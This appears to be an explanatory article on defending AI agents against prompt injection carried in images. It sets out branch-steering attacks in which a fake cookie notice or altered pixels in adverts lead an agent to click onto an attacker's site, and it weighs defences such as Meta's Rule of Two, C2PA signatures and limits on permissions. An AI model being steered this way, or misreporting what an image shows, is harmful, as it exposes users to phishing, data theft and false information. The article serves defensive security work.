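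An image can't add a step to the plan, so it can't make the agent email a password file during a shopping task. But it can affect which branch the software follows, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". In one of their attacks, an advert contained a fake cookie notice. The plan included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advert and went to the attacker's site. In another, altered pixels in an advert made the vision-language model return the wrong coordinates for a button.

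CaMeL's labels do little to prevent this. A rule can forbid sending money to an unknown recipient, but the coordinates of a click don't show whether it will log in, delete a file or open an advert. The researchers also tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion. Both attacks still succeeded in some form, and the second opinion raised the total cost to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

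### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two offers a simpler test for the many developers who will not rebuild an agent around two models. Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check when an agent can do all three of these things in one session: process untrusted inputs, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally.

Meta uses an email assistant to show how a developer can choose which property to give up:

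- Without untrusted inputs, the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders.
- Without private data, it works in a test environment with no real mailbox.
- Without free communication, it sends messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

An agent's properties can also change during a session. It might start by searching the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens private files. Any instruction from a web image would still be in the prompt, but the agent could no longer send the files out.

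These restrictions make agents less convenient. An assistant that answers only known contacts can't handle a new customer's enquiry. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses, such as agents working in the background, don't fit the rule well because stopping for approval would defeat their purpose. The restrictions interfere less when a task needs only narrow permissions, as Progent's results suggest.

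### What a signed image proves

A rule that admits only trusted images requires a way to recognise them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed records to media files. A record can list an image's creator, the time it was made, the camera or AI system used, and any edits. The signature shows who issued the record and whether the protected parts of the file have changed since it was signed.

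A valid signature does not show that the image is harmless or that its record is true. Someone could write instructions for an AI model on a sheet of paper and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The signature would be genuine, and a model might still follow the instructions. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that a record can claim human authorship and pass the check even if an AI model generated the picture.

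*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the C2PA standard leaves some parts of a file unprotected, which let the researchers change the location recorded in a signed photograph without detection. The standard also doesn't require software to check whether the signer's certificate is still valid. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate after someone used the camera to sign an AI-generated image, but more than six months later an Adobe tool still accepted the signature. The researchers call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence.

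Few images carry these records. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a statistics page from the press industry's standards body, reports them in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) on 1 July 2026, and four of those 15 came from IPTC's own site. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports a higher share, 5.8% of 31,734 images submitted to a Japanese checking tool between 16 September and 1 November. The share may be higher because people who use such a tool probably submit more AI-generated pictures than average, and some AI image generators add these records automatically.

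An agent that accepted only signed images would therefore have rejected more than 99% of the images in IPTC's sample. Screenshots and most uploads also remove the C2PA record (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), so an agent that works from screenshots has no signature to check. For now, C2PA is most useful when the same organisation produces and checks the images, such as a newspaper that accepts pictures from its own photographers.

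### Official guidance and the dispute over full prevention

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to plan for attacks that succeed. Software outside the model should limit what the system can do. A model processing content from a stranger should have no more privileges than that stranger would. Developers should also log tool calls, because an attacker often needs several attempts and failed calls can give an early warning. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the task without a language model.

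The post also notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models.

In the United States, NIST has consulted companies about human approval of agents' actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argued that software should ask people to approve only high-impact or uncertain actions. Perplexity and Anthropic described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit it by tiring reviewers or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

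Experts disagree about whether better models could prevent prompt injection altogether. David C thinks this may never happen, and Pant and colleagues' proof supports that view for models that process trusted and untrusted content together. Meta calls prompt injection unsolved but presents its rule as necessary only until research produces reliable detection. A security blogger commenting on Meta's post wrote that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still believed the problem could be fixed.

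Recent results give the optimists some support. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested three Claude models with the automated check switched on, and no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. But the attackers had developed their attacks against an older Claude model, not these models or the check. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, the result would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of scenarios. Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Limits on permissions make sense on either view, since nobody claims today's models are perfectly safe.

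### False answers and the other harms

None of these limits prevents a misled model from giving a false answer that the user believes. Separating the models doesn't prevent this either, because the quarantined model can still misreport what a picture shows. The remaining defense is to check the answer against another source or the original image. This takes time, and people who routinely approve an agent's requests may be just as quick to accept its answers.

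The table shows how each measure affects the four harms.

| Measure | False information | Phishing | Data theft | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | No effect | Stops the agent from submitting forms, but not the user from opening a link | Stops it if the agent has no private data or no way to send it | Stops the agent from running programs, but not the user |
| Confirmation before sensitive actions | No effect | Helps if the user reads the request | Helps if the user reads the request | Helps if the user reads the request |
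| Preview of the image | Reveals text that appears on resizing | Same | Same | Same |
| Blocked outbound addresses and image loading | No effect | Can stop the agent from opening a fake site | Strong, unless an approved address can receive stolen data | Can stop the agent from downloading a file |
| Isolated execution | No effect | Little effect | Protects files outside the isolated environment | Limits the damage |
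| File scanning | No effect | No effect | Only if malware steals the data | Stops malware it recognises |
| Password managers and passkeys | No effect | Protect logins, but not card numbers or payments | Protect accounts from stolen logins | No effect |
| Separate models for reading and planning | Little effect | Stops added steps, but not a misleading link | Stops added steps, and labels can block a wrong recipient | Stops commands that are not in the plan |
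| Check for a C2PA signature | Identifies the signer, but not whether the image is harmless | Same | Same | Same |
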